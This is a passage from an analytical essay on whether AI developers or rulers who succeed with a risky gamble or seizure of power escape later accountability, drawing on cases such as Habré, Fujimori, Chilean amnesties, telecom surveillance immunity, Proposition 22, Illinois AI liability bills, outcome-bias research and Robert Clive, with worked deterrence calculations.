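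The U.S. Justice Department has long held that it cannot prosecute a sitting president. The special counsel, Jack Smith, therefore asked Judge Chutkan to dismiss the case against Trump, in a motion that emptywheel's *Without Prejudice* (2024) reproduces. The department had concluded that even pausing the case until Trump left office would not comply with the bar on prosecution. Smith wrote that this bar did not depend on the merits of the prosecution, "which the Government stands fully behind" (quoted in The Dispatch). Chutkan dismissed the case on 25 November 2024, and no court ruled on whether Trump had committed the crimes he was charged with.

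Her order allows prosecutors to charge Trump again after he leaves office in January 2029, CBS News reported. By then the usual five-year limit for federal crimes will have expired, unless a court decides that it stopped running while he was president.

Trump left office in January 2021, so he had not succeeded in what prosecutors accused him of attempting. The case is relevant because his position changed before trial. Voters returned him to power knowing about the charges, which differs from an escape by force, and his supporters can fairly say that he answered to the electorate. The directors of an AI company have no comparable immunity, although a few could acquire it by winning office or benefit from an ally who had it.

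### Hissène Habré and Alberto Fujimori

Late judgment sometimes reaches people who once seemed untouchable. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and his secret police tortured and killed thousands of people. His former army commander, Idriss Déby, overthrew him, and Habré fled to Senegal. Victims filed a complaint there in 2000, but Senegal did not bring him to trial for more than a decade.

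In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had to prosecute Habré or extradite him, and Senegalese voters elected a new president, Macky Sall, who was willing to act. Senegal and the African Union set up a special court, which sentenced Habré to life in prison in May 2016. He died in custody in 2021.

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990, then shut down Congress with the army's support in 1992. He fled to Japan in November 2000 after a leaked video showed his intelligence chief bribing a congressman. Japan refused to extradite him because he was a Japanese citizen. In 2005 he travelled to Chile, which sent him back to Peru two years later. In April 2009 a Peruvian court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for killings by an army death squad in 1991 and 1992, despite an amnesty he had signed. He spent most of the next fourteen years in prison.

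Habré and Fujimori had both lost power and left the countries they ruled before their trials. Each then depended on a foreign government that could stop protecting him. Habré lived safely in Senegal until its leaders changed, and Fujimori might have avoided prison by staying in Japan.

Evidence also survived. In 2001 researchers from Human Rights Watch found thousands of Habré's secret-police documents in an abandoned building in Chad's capital. Delay can help a court because documents come to light and witnesses become less afraid to talk once a ruler has gone. But an AI developer's most important records would be on its own computers, and it might delete them long before it lost any power.

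### Would an AI winner lose power?

Actors who were judged late seem to have lost power first, although a few famous cases cannot show how often losing power leads to a trial. An AI company could lose power in ordinary ways: rivals might overtake it, its board might dismiss the directors, or a new government might be less friendly. Developers are only months apart at present, and the Meta ruling shows that a company can look dominant when a case begins and face strong competition when it ends. If success with AI resembles success in other industries, a court could still judge the winner after its advantage had gone, provided that the time limit had not expired and the records still existed.

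A ruler or a company that used AI to make its position permanent would be much harder to outlast. Habré fell to a former commander who turned against him, and a leaked video brought down Fujimori. If such a ruler or company had replaced its commanders and officials with AI systems loyal only to it, it would have fewer people to fear. Old age eventually removes a ruler but not a company, and a successor may have good reasons to protect the founders.

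Even temporary power would weaken deterrence considerably. Suppose the directors are sure that a court will be able to try them ten years after they succeed, with the same 80% chance of enforcing the penalty. The penalty of 125 that was enough to deter them when judgment was immediate would have to rise to 324 at an annual discount rate of 10%. At 30%, it would have to be more than 1,700, or seventeen times what success is worth to them.

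## Rewriting: how the law can excuse a decision before or after it is taken

Even a prompt and independent court must let a winner go if the legislature has excused their actions. A legislature can do this before the decision, while a lawsuit is pending or after a conviction. In criminal law, it is also much freer to forgive past acts than to punish them retroactively, so later changes in the law tend to favour whoever holds power by then.

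### New punishment and new forgiveness

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time or increase the penalty afterwards. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), Justice Samuel Chase explained that the ban does not cover a law that "mollifies the rigor" of the criminal law. Many other countries make the same distinction. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, bars heavier penalties for past acts but requires that offenders benefit if a later law reduces the penalty.

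A US president can also pardon a federal crime at any time after it happens, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974 before anyone had charged him. A pardon does not cover state crimes or private lawsuits.

The asymmetry matters for AI because a dangerous deployment may break no criminal law when it happens. If legislators later make it a crime, they can punish only laboratories that do it after that. But a friendly legislature can excuse a deployment that was already a crime when it happened.

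In the earlier example, a penalty of 120 deterred directors who were 95% sure of success, as long as courts could punish successes as reliably as failures. If the directors see an even chance that a friendly legislature will excuse them after a success, the penalty needed rises to 231. If a hostile legislature could double the penalty in the other half of cases, 120 would be enough again. In criminal law, however, a legislature can excuse the directors after the fact but cannot increase their penalty.

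The ban on retroactive punishment is justified because it protects people from vindictive governments. Without it, a ruler who had seized power with AI could declare that opposing the takeover had been a crime. The treaty makes an exception for acts that the community of nations already recognised as criminal. That exception might cover mass killing during a coup, but it is unlikely to cover the launch of a risky product.

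### Superfund and the exception for civil law

American legislatures have more freedom to impose liability for past conduct in civil law than in criminal law. The best-known example is the Superfund law, which Congress passed in December 1980 after chemicals seeped into homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried about 21,000 tons of waste there in the 1940s and early 1950s. Superfund made companies pay to clean up old sites even if they had broken no law and taken reasonable care. If nobody could separate one company's share of the damage from another's, the government could collect the full cost from either one.

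Northeastern Pharmaceutical, a small manufacturer, had its waste buried on a Missouri farm in 1971 and went out of business before Congress passed the Superfund law. In 1986, a federal appeals court upheld the government's claim under that law and held two of the company's former officers personally liable. People who run AI companies could therefore have to pay under a law passed after they made their decision.

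The Supreme Court has set some limits. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it ruled that a company that had left coal mining in the 1960s did not have to pay for retired miners' health care under a 1992 law, although the five justices in the majority disagreed about why.

Superfund also makes companies pay for waste that is still in the ground, but a dangerous deployment that turned out well leaves nothing to clean up. A tax could avoid this problem. In 1997 Britain's new Labour government collected about £5.2 billion from privatised utilities through a one-off windfall tax, arguing that its predecessor had sold them too cheaply. The government did not have to prove that the utilities had harmed anyone.

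Both laws needed a legislature willing to confront an industry. A winner would only have to block such a law, which is usually easier than passing one, especially in the US Congress. Even Superfund was weakened this way when Congress let its taxes on oil and chemicals expire in 1995. Congress did not begin to restore them until 2021.

### Immunity for the telephone companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants, and telephone companies helped. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. Customers soon sued AT&T and other companies, relying partly on evidence from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who described a secret room in the company's San Francisco building.

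Federal wiretapping law allows damages of $10,000 or more for each person, so the companies could have owed $10 billion or more for a million customers. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the main case against AT&T, rejecting the argument that the lawsuit would expose state secrets.

Two years later, Congress voted to end the suits, by 293 to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. Its 2008 law required a court to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the surveillance was lawful and authorised by the president. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but the surveillance itself did not have to be legal. Walker dismissed dozens of cases in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2011. The same day, the appeals court revived a suit against the government,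 but courts eventually dismissed that one too, without deciding whether the surveillance was legal.

This is the clearest example of rewriting among the cases so far. The plaintiffs had survived the first attempt to dismiss their case and the judge was independent, but a new statute stopped him from reaching a verdict. The companies lobbied for the statute, but the government's dependence on them probably mattered more. The Senate Intelligence Committee had warned in 2007 that companies might be unwilling to help in future without immunity.

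The companies could fairly say that they had trusted the president during an emergency. Qwest, a smaller rival, reportedly refused to hand over customers' call records without a court's approval, so it did not need the immunity that Congress granted. The immunity was most valuable to the companies that had questioned the government's requests least. An AI developer helping a government with an operation of doubtful legality could conclude that lawmakers would protect it later even if it did not question whether the operation was legal.

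### Amnesties in Chile and Peru

Rulers who control the legislature can excuse themselves. In April 1978 Chile's military government, under General Augusto Pinochet, decreed an amnesty for crimes committed between the coup of 11 September 1973 and 10 March 1978, the period in which most of its killings and disappearances took place. Turkey's generals wrote a similar protection for themselves into the 1982 constitution.

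Chile's amnesty decree left out one case, the 1976 car bombing in Washington in which the regime's agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister. Pinochet could silence his own courts, but he had to take account of the United States, a stronger government that was pressing for justice. Manuel Contreras, who had headed Pinochet's secret police, went to prison for the murder in 1995, while the amnesty still protected him from trial for many killings inside Chile.

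Peru's amnesty shows how a ruler can respond when a judge resists. In November 1991 an army death squad shot dead 15 people at a party in Barrios Altos, a poor district of Lima. When a judge, Antonia Saquicuray, began to investigate the squad in 1995, during Alberto Fujimori's presidency, Congress quickly passed an amnesty. She ruled that it did not apply to her case, and within weeks Congress passed a second law forbidding judges to review the first.

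In March 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against most Latin American states, ruled that the two laws "lack legal effect". It held that no state may use an amnesty to prevent the punishment of serious human rights violations such as torture and extrajudicial killing. Peruvian courts followed the ruling, which helped make Fujimori's own conviction possible. But he had fled four months before the ruling, and the government that replaced him had already accepted Peru's responsibility. The ruling would probably not have had much effect while he still controlled the army.

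Chilean judges also got around their country's amnesty, by reasoning that a disappearance is an ongoing kidnapping if no body has been found, so the crime did not end before the amnesty's cut-off date. The Supreme Court accepted this in 2004, 26 years after the amnesty was decreed. In 2006 the Inter-American Court ruled that the amnesty itself was incompatible with Chile's obligations. Governments have nevertheless continued to enact amnesties, and Peru passed another for soldiers and police in August 2025.

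These rulings would help against someone who used AI to seize power by force in a country that accepts the court's authority, but not against American directors whose gamble succeeded. The United States never ratified the treaty that gives the court that authority, and the violations the court was addressing do not include exposing people to a risk.

### Uber and Proposition 22

A company that is popular enough may be able to break or bend a rule until legislators or voters change it. Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010 without a taxi licence, and continued after city and state officials ordered it to stop. The state's regulator issued it a $20,000 citation in 2012 and created a new legal category for such companies the following year.

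The dispute over drivers' pay was much more expensive. A California law that took effect in January 2020 made it hard for Uber and Lyft to treat drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. That August, Judge Ethan Schulman ordered both companies to comply. They threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court temporarily let them continue as before.

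Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million supporting Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt them. Opponents, mostly trade unions, spent about a tenth as much. Almost 59% of voters approved it in November 2020. Uber's shares rose more than 14% the next day, adding roughly $9 billion to its value. The whole market rose that day, but even a quarter of Uber's gain would have been ten times what all the companies spent.

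A union and several drivers challenged the measure. A judge struck it down in 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in July 2024.

Proposition 22 applied mainly to the future, and officials kept pursuing the companies for wages from earlier years. It also gave drivers some benefits, including a minimum rate of pay for time spent on trips. Many voters presumably wanted cheap rides and believed drivers who said they liked flexible hours. If so, the companies persuaded voters as well as outspending their opponents. But they could credibly threaten to withdraw because millions of people had come to rely on them while the law was in dispute. An AI company that ran much of the economy could make the same threat with far more effect.

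Heavy campaign spending did not always succeed. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a May 2016 local vote in Austin, Texas, to avoid fingerprint checks on drivers, but they lost and left the city. A year later the Texas legislature passed a law that overrode Austin's rules, and the companies returned. AI companies that dislike state laws can similarly ask Congress to override them.

### The proposed liability shield in Illinois

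An Illinois bill would have excused AI developers in advance, whereas in the examples so far the law changed after companies or rulers had acted. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It applied to "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. An advanced AI model would have to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

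A developer would be liable for such harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until release, and publish a summary of its test results. It could choose its own risk thresholds and redact trade secrets.

Oddly, the shield could have given a developer more protection when its system did more damage. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a system that breaks into payment networks on its own and does $900 million of damage. The victims could sue for negligence. If the damage came to $1.1 billion, they would have to prove recklessness to recover anything from the developer.

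Under the main argument, the threat of punishment still works for recoverable failures, but a shield like this removes much of that threat for the worst of them. In the first worked example, courts punished 80% of recoverable failures, and a penalty of 438 was enough to deter the directors. If plaintiffs could prove recklessness in only one in eight of the cases that courts punished, the rate would fall to 10% and the penalty would have to rise to 3,500. The shield would already be law when the directors decided, so they would not need to predict what a future legislature might do.

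Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A court might well find the invented laboratory reckless, since its own staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. But the plaintiffs would have to obtain that estimate, and a developer would be safer from liability if it had never asked for one. The shield would also protect directors who were honestly overconfident.

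*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when its activities are highly dangerous, so the bill set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

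Anthropic supported SB 3261, a bill by another Democratic senator, Mary Edly-Allen. It would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and, according to Munis, made them liable for severe harm that their models caused to children. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) also lists whistleblower protections, outside audits and civil penalties, and shows that the bill had seven co-sponsors by the end of February.

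The Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead adopted another of Edly-Allen's bills, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. He said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability, the Daily Herald reported.

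The new law includes the audits, whistleblower protection and penalties that SB 3261 proposed, but not SB 3444's shield. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers will need yearly independent audits from 2028 and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law gives victims no new right to sue.

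Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI also endorsed SB 315. The outcome is good evidence that a leading developer could not simply obtain immunity from a state legislature in 2026, but weaker evidence that the state can deter one. A fine of $3 million is 0.0003% of $1 trillion, so most of the law's value will have to come from the audits and reports, which could give a court the evidence it needs.

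### Federal pre-emption of state AI laws

The US Congress can pre-empt state law, replacing it with federal rules or with none. This could stop state courts and attorneys general from reviewing AI companies. Pre-emption can also end cases already in progress. In 2005 Congress ordered courts to dismiss most pending suits that blamed gun makers for crimes committed with their products. The law left some exceptions, and Remington's insurers paid $73 million in 2022 to families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School.

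Congress has so far refused to do anything similar for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but six months later Illinois and other states were passing more of them (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

In June 2026 the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reported that it requires outside audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and that its sponsors narrowed the pre-emption after seven weeks of consultation.

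Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block a release, and override state AI laws. By mid-November Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wrote that the members elected that month wanted heavier regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

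Only some of these proposals would benefit a winner. The Senate draft would take power from the states, but it would also create an advance control that no state has. A bill that replaced state negligence claims with reporting duties alone would be much closer to SB 3444. *In The News*, from the Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, quotes an article in which Dean Ball called a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind.

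The Justice Department has also supported a company directly. Minnesota banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026, claiming that the ban violated free speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department filed a brief supporting the company. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September. The main reasons, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, were that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed. Even with the department's support, xAI could not quickly stop a state law, although the judge's reasons left the free speech question open.

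### The case for immunity

Some arguments for limiting liability are reasonable. Insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe whose likelihood they cannot estimate, and companies may then abandon a useful technology. Congress accepted this argument in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act to cap what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. In exchange, operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if one of them has a serious accident. The two sources now provide about $16 billion for victims. SB 3444 offered developers protection without requiring insurance or a fund, so victims would have carried the risk. The nuclear arrangement is more defensible, though the cap still spares operators from paying for the whole risk they create.

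OpenAI mainly argues that rules should be uniform. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and PPC Land reported that it gave similar reasons for backing SB 3444. Fifty different testing regimes would waste effort, but uniform rules can be strict, as the Senate draft would be, and a developer can follow the same safety rules everywhere while still paying for harm it causes. Uniformity also weakens later review, because a winner that faced only federal officials would have fewer reviewers to overcome than HSBC did.

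Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing should prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". That is the right priority for irreversible decisions, but it would be a poor reason to remove liability. Tests can miss things, and a developer that might have to pay damages has more reason to tell the testers what it knows.

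Immunity can also reward companies for cooperating with the state. The telephone companies received it for helping with surveillance. Under SB 3444, a developer that had written a safety protocol could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to let a federal agency examine its models. Such access is valuable, but the developer would qualify by signing the agreement, whatever the agency found. If the developer released a model after a bad result, anyone the model harmed would still have to prove that the developer had been reckless. A better rule would protect only developers that had fixed the serious problems the agency identified.

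## Why reviewers may excuse a success without being pressed

Reviewers who are glad about what happened may excuse a winner who has neither influence over them nor legal immunity. Suppose nobody has paid or threatened the parliamentary committee in the opening example, its hearing starts on time, and the law allows it to punish the directors. Its members might still let the directors off because the deployment turned out well.

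This has the same effect on deterrence as capture. In the earlier example, a penalty of 120 stopped directors who were 95% sure of success, as long as courts punished successes as often as failures. If independent judges excused three quarters of the successes they could have punished, the chance of enforcement after a success would fall from 80% to 20%. The directors would then face a penalty in 22.2% of cases, which is the sum of 0.95 × 0.2 for successes and 0.04 × 0.8 for recoverable failures. The remaining 1% of outcomes are terminal failures, which nobody can punish. The penalty would have to be about 428 to outweigh the directors' expected gain of 95.

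### Experiments on outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, looked for it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students the experimenters asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

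An outcome can be fair evidence of a decision's quality if the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, might suggest that the surgeon overlooked a warning sign. To rule out this kind of inference, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to judge choices about money that depended on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have had private information. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated gambles that won about 10 points higher than identical gambles that lost.

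In the last experiment, each of 111 students read about only one outcome, so they could not compare two versions of the same case. They imagined that another student had chosen which decks of cards to bet on, on behalf of both of them. When the bets won, 18 became more willing to let that student choose again and one became less willing. When the bets lost, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

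Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider when the physician made the decision than when the patient did, and a laboratory taking a risk on the public's behalf is more like the physician. Unlike the original students, most participants thought the outcome should count. The 44 who thought it should not still rated the decision higher after a success, at 1.71 against 0.96.

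Neither study included people who did not know the outcome, so the gap might come mostly from harshness towards failure. In that case, a lucky laboratory would get roughly the verdict it deserved. The surgery was also a reasonable choice for a man who stood to benefit from it, and people might be less forgiving of a company that had risked everyone's lives without asking. However, *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) cites research that found the same bias in judgments about ethics.

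Success can also change what reviewers think the risk was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. A committee that knew of the success might likewise decide that the laboratory's staff had always been too pessimistic. Or the committee might never meet. Baron and Hershey remark that "we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry" into policies that turn out well.

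### Two laboratories, one of them lucky

Imagine that two laboratories deploy similar systems without permission on the same day. The systems have the same test results, and the staff of each laboratory put the chance of a disaster at 10%. One system works, and its makers become rich. The other disables hospitals in several countries, and 5,000 people die.

A forum that judges by results will honour the first group of directors and imprison the second, even though both had the same evidence and made the same choices. If it judges by what the directors knew, it must find both groups equally reckless. Only the unlucky laboratory has victims to compensate, but a court can order compensation without deciding that the laboratory's directors behaved worse.

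The example understates the case for judging by results. Suppose the disaster does 1,000 units of harm. A court could charge the unlucky laboratory 1,000 and the lucky one nothing, or it could charge each of them 100. Before deployment, a laboratory that accepts the 10% estimate expects to lose 100 under either policy, and the first policy spares the court from estimating the risk. But like any policy that punishes only failures, the first works poorly if the laboratory is overconfident, can't pay, or causes a terminal failure. The second would charge the laboratory 100 whatever it believed about the risk.

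In real cases, the committee will not know exactly how large the risk was, so the outcome is some evidence of its size. Suppose the committee initially considers a 1% risk and a 10% risk equally likely. A disaster raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 91%, but a success lowers it only to 48%. A single success is therefore almost no reason to rule out recklessness, even though a disaster would be a good reason to suspect it.

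Reviewers can try to correct for outcome bias. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises people who review colleagues' decisions to consider the information available at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which the bias shrank when attention was first drawn to the decision-maker's intentions. But directors who expect to be judged on what they knew have a reason to avoid obtaining alarming estimates, or to write their records with a later hearing in mind. A court would also have to consider what the directors should have found out.

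The law often considers both conduct and its outcome. In England, dangerous driving carries up to two years in prison, while causing death by dangerous driving can carry a life sentence. Luck can greatly affect the sentence, but a dangerous driver who kills no one has still committed a crime, because the law forbids the driving itself.

### Moral luck

Philosophers disagree about whether the lucky laboratory's directors would deserve less blame. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams started the modern debate in 1976 with two papers on "moral luck", which arises when people judge someone for something that depended partly on chance. In one of Nagel's examples, a parent leaves a baby in a bath with the taps running, then runs back upstairs. The parent has done something awful if the baby has drowned, but has only been careless if it hasn't.

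Nagel did not think there was an easy solution. It seems unfair to blame people for what they cannot control, but their characters and circumstances are also largely outside their control, so applying that principle consistently would leave little to judge. Norvin Richards and others reply that equally careless people deserve equal blame, and that results only affect how much others can tell about their carelessness.

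Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves a family that needs him to develop his art on a tropical island. The painter cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the painter's choice. If he turns out to be a poor painter, nothing justifies the harm he did. If an injury on the voyage stops him from painting, the project fails, but nobody learns whether he was right about his talent.

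The directors of a lucky laboratory could argue in the same way that the result justified the terrible risk they took. But Williams did not think that success would necessarily give the painter an answer to his family, who could still reproach him. The public would be in the family's position, although it might have gained far more from the gamble than the painter's family did. The cause of the success should matter too, because directors whose safety methods worked have a better defence than directors who avoided disaster only because an unrelated fault stopped their system. A committee that looks only at the result cannot tell these cases apart.

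Even someone who accepts moral luck can think that acting without permission was wrong whatever the result.

### Robert Clive before the House of Commons

Robert Clive commanded troops for the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. At Plassey in June 1757, he led about 3,200 men against the ruler of Bengal, who had nearly 70,000. Clive had first voted to wait, then changed his mind. He won largely because he had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, an enemy commander who kept much of the ruler's army out of the battle. Mir Jafar became ruler, and Clive received £234,000. Two years later, Clive gained an income of £27,000 a year from land around Calcutta.

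Parliament began to investigate in 1772, when the company was in financial trouble. In May 1773 the House of Commons agreed that anything won by the state's forces belonged to the state, and that its servants could not lawfully keep it. General John Burgoyne, who had led the inquiry, then proposed a resolution that Clive had obtained the £234,000 through his official powers and had abused them. The House kept the statement that Clive had obtained the money, but voted 155 to 95 to remove the words about his powers and the abuse. It then resolved unanimously that he had rendered "great and meritorious services to his country".

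Clive's wealth and allies probably helped him, but they do not seem to be the main reason the vote went his way. The Solicitor-General, Alexander Wedderburn, defended him in the debate, and George III gave him new honours during the inquiry. Clive had also used his fortune to buy land and influence over parliamentary seats. But 31 members would have had to change sides to reverse the vote, and he controlled only a handful. The Attorney-General spoke against him, and according to the historian Macaulay in his 1840 essay *Lord Clive*, Clive was widely hated and no powerful faction supported him.

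Gratitude explains more, since the House accepted the general rule but would not apply it to Clive, whom it went on to thank. Some members also had honest doubts about the case, because the company had not forbidden such gifts in 1757, its directors had approved of Clive's conduct, and sixteen years had passed. Burgoyne replied that if time could excuse such acts, Parliament should pass "a statute of limitation of robbery".

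The House was also judging a success from which Britain had profited. In 1767 the company had agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, which it could afford only because of Bengal's revenues. No member represented the people of Bengal, where a famine that began in 1769 killed perhaps a third of the population. Critics at the time said the company had made it worse. A committee judging an AI developer could have the same defect if its own country had gained from the system and others had been harmed.

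Clive had to explain himself at length and complained that the committee had treated him like a sheep-stealer, but he kept his money. That summer Parliament passed a law tightening its control over the company. Excusing one man while restricting his successors can work reasonably well when the conduct is likely to recur, but not for a decision that someone makes only once.

### Judges whom the success has shaped

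Macaulay accepted that an ordinary criminal court should not weigh a defendant's services against a crime. But he thought that great rulers should be judged by "the tribunal which anticipates the verdict of history", which would weigh the good they did against the bad. He approved of the Commons' decision on that basis.

Macaulay was not a neutral judge of Clive, because he owed part of his career to the empire that Clive had helped to found. In the 1830s he had served on the council that governed British India. His essay reviewed a biography by Sir John Malcolm, a former governor of Bombay, who had worked from family papers supplied by Clive's son. This does not prove Macaulay wrong, and he did condemn some of what Clive had done. But Clive's success had affected both Macaulay's position and the records he could read.

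Opinion of Clive did eventually change. Modern historians have severely criticised his rule, and in 2020 and 2021 two English schools decided to rename houses named after him, although Shropshire Council voted 28 to 17 to keep his statue. People can come to reject a success that enriched their own country, but here much of the change came after the empire had ended.

Success with transformative AI could shape its reviewers more thoroughly. They might owe their income or a cure for a disease to the winner's system, and they might rely on that system to search the records of its own deployment. The winner could also help to create later reviewers and shape their values, if people become able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, of their children and even of their own future selves. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* presents this ability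 as a serious possibility, not a confident forecast.

Some later reviewers might not exist if the decision had gone the other way, because a change on that scale alters who meets whom and which children are born. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that people can be glad to be alive even if the choice that led to their birth was not right. A failure that kills everyone also leaves nobody to disapprove. If a series of gambles could end only in success or in such a failure, every review that took place would follow a success, however reckless the gambles had been.

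### When approval is evidence

Approval is evidence that a decision was right only if reviewers are less likely to approve of wrong decisions. Suppose independent judges approve of 80% of right decisions and 30% of wrong ones. If a decision initially had a 50% chance of being right, their approval raises that to 73%. If judges shaped by the winner approve of 95% of right decisions and 90% of wrong ones, their approval raises it only to 51%. Their disapproval would be much more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%.

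These percentages are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely. But approval deserves more weight when it comes from people who lost out from the decision or who live in countries the winner does not dominate, because they have less reason to flatter the winner. It is also more convincing when reviewers have seen the damaging records and when their colleagues have criticised the winner without suffering for it.

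Even well-informed approval may not settle the question before the committee. People living a century later could know better than anyone in the laboratory whether the new world was good, but they could not consent on behalf of the people whom the laboratory had exposed to a 10% risk. What those people thought about the risk before the deployment is better evidence about consent, and the success could not have influenced it.

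## What happened to rulers who seized power and to those who failed

People have seized governments far more often than they have taken comparable gambles with technology. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. If success puts people beyond later review, the leaders of the successful coups should have escaped punishment much more often than the leaders of the 230 that failed.

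With odds like these, punishing only failures should be a fairly strong deterrent. Suppose a plotter has a 50% chance of success, values success at 100, and expects the courts to punish 80% of failures. A penalty of 125 would offset the expected gain of 50. For the AI directors in the earlier example, who were 95% sure of success, the penalty would have to be 2,375. People still attempt coups, perhaps because they rate their chances much higher than 50%.

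### Yoon Suk Yeol and Jair Bolsonaro

On the night of 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, although the country was not at war. Soldiers entered the parliament building, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Investigators arrested him six weeks later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

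A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The only other sentence the law allows for that crime is death, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty...* (2026). Prosecutors asked for the death penalty at the trial and again on appeal. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 and that Yoon still calls his martial law decree a legitimate use of his powers.

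Yoon faces nine other criminal cases. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, mainly for using his security service to obstruct his arrest. On 4 December an appeals court reduced his sentence in another case from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). He had sent drones into North Korea, hoping to provoke an attack he could use as a pretext for martial law.

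Just Security reported that the trial court chose life imprisonment over death partly because Yoon's plan was not very sophisticated and there had been efforts to limit the use of force. A more capable plotter would have risked a heavier sentence but been less likely to end up in court.

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president until the end of 2022, plotted a coup after losing that year's election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The heads of the army and the air force testified that he had discussed with them how to overturn the result and that they had refused to take part. In September 2025 a panel of Supreme Court judges sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He denied the charges. The officers who seized power in Brazil in 1964 governed for 21 years and never stood trial for the coup.

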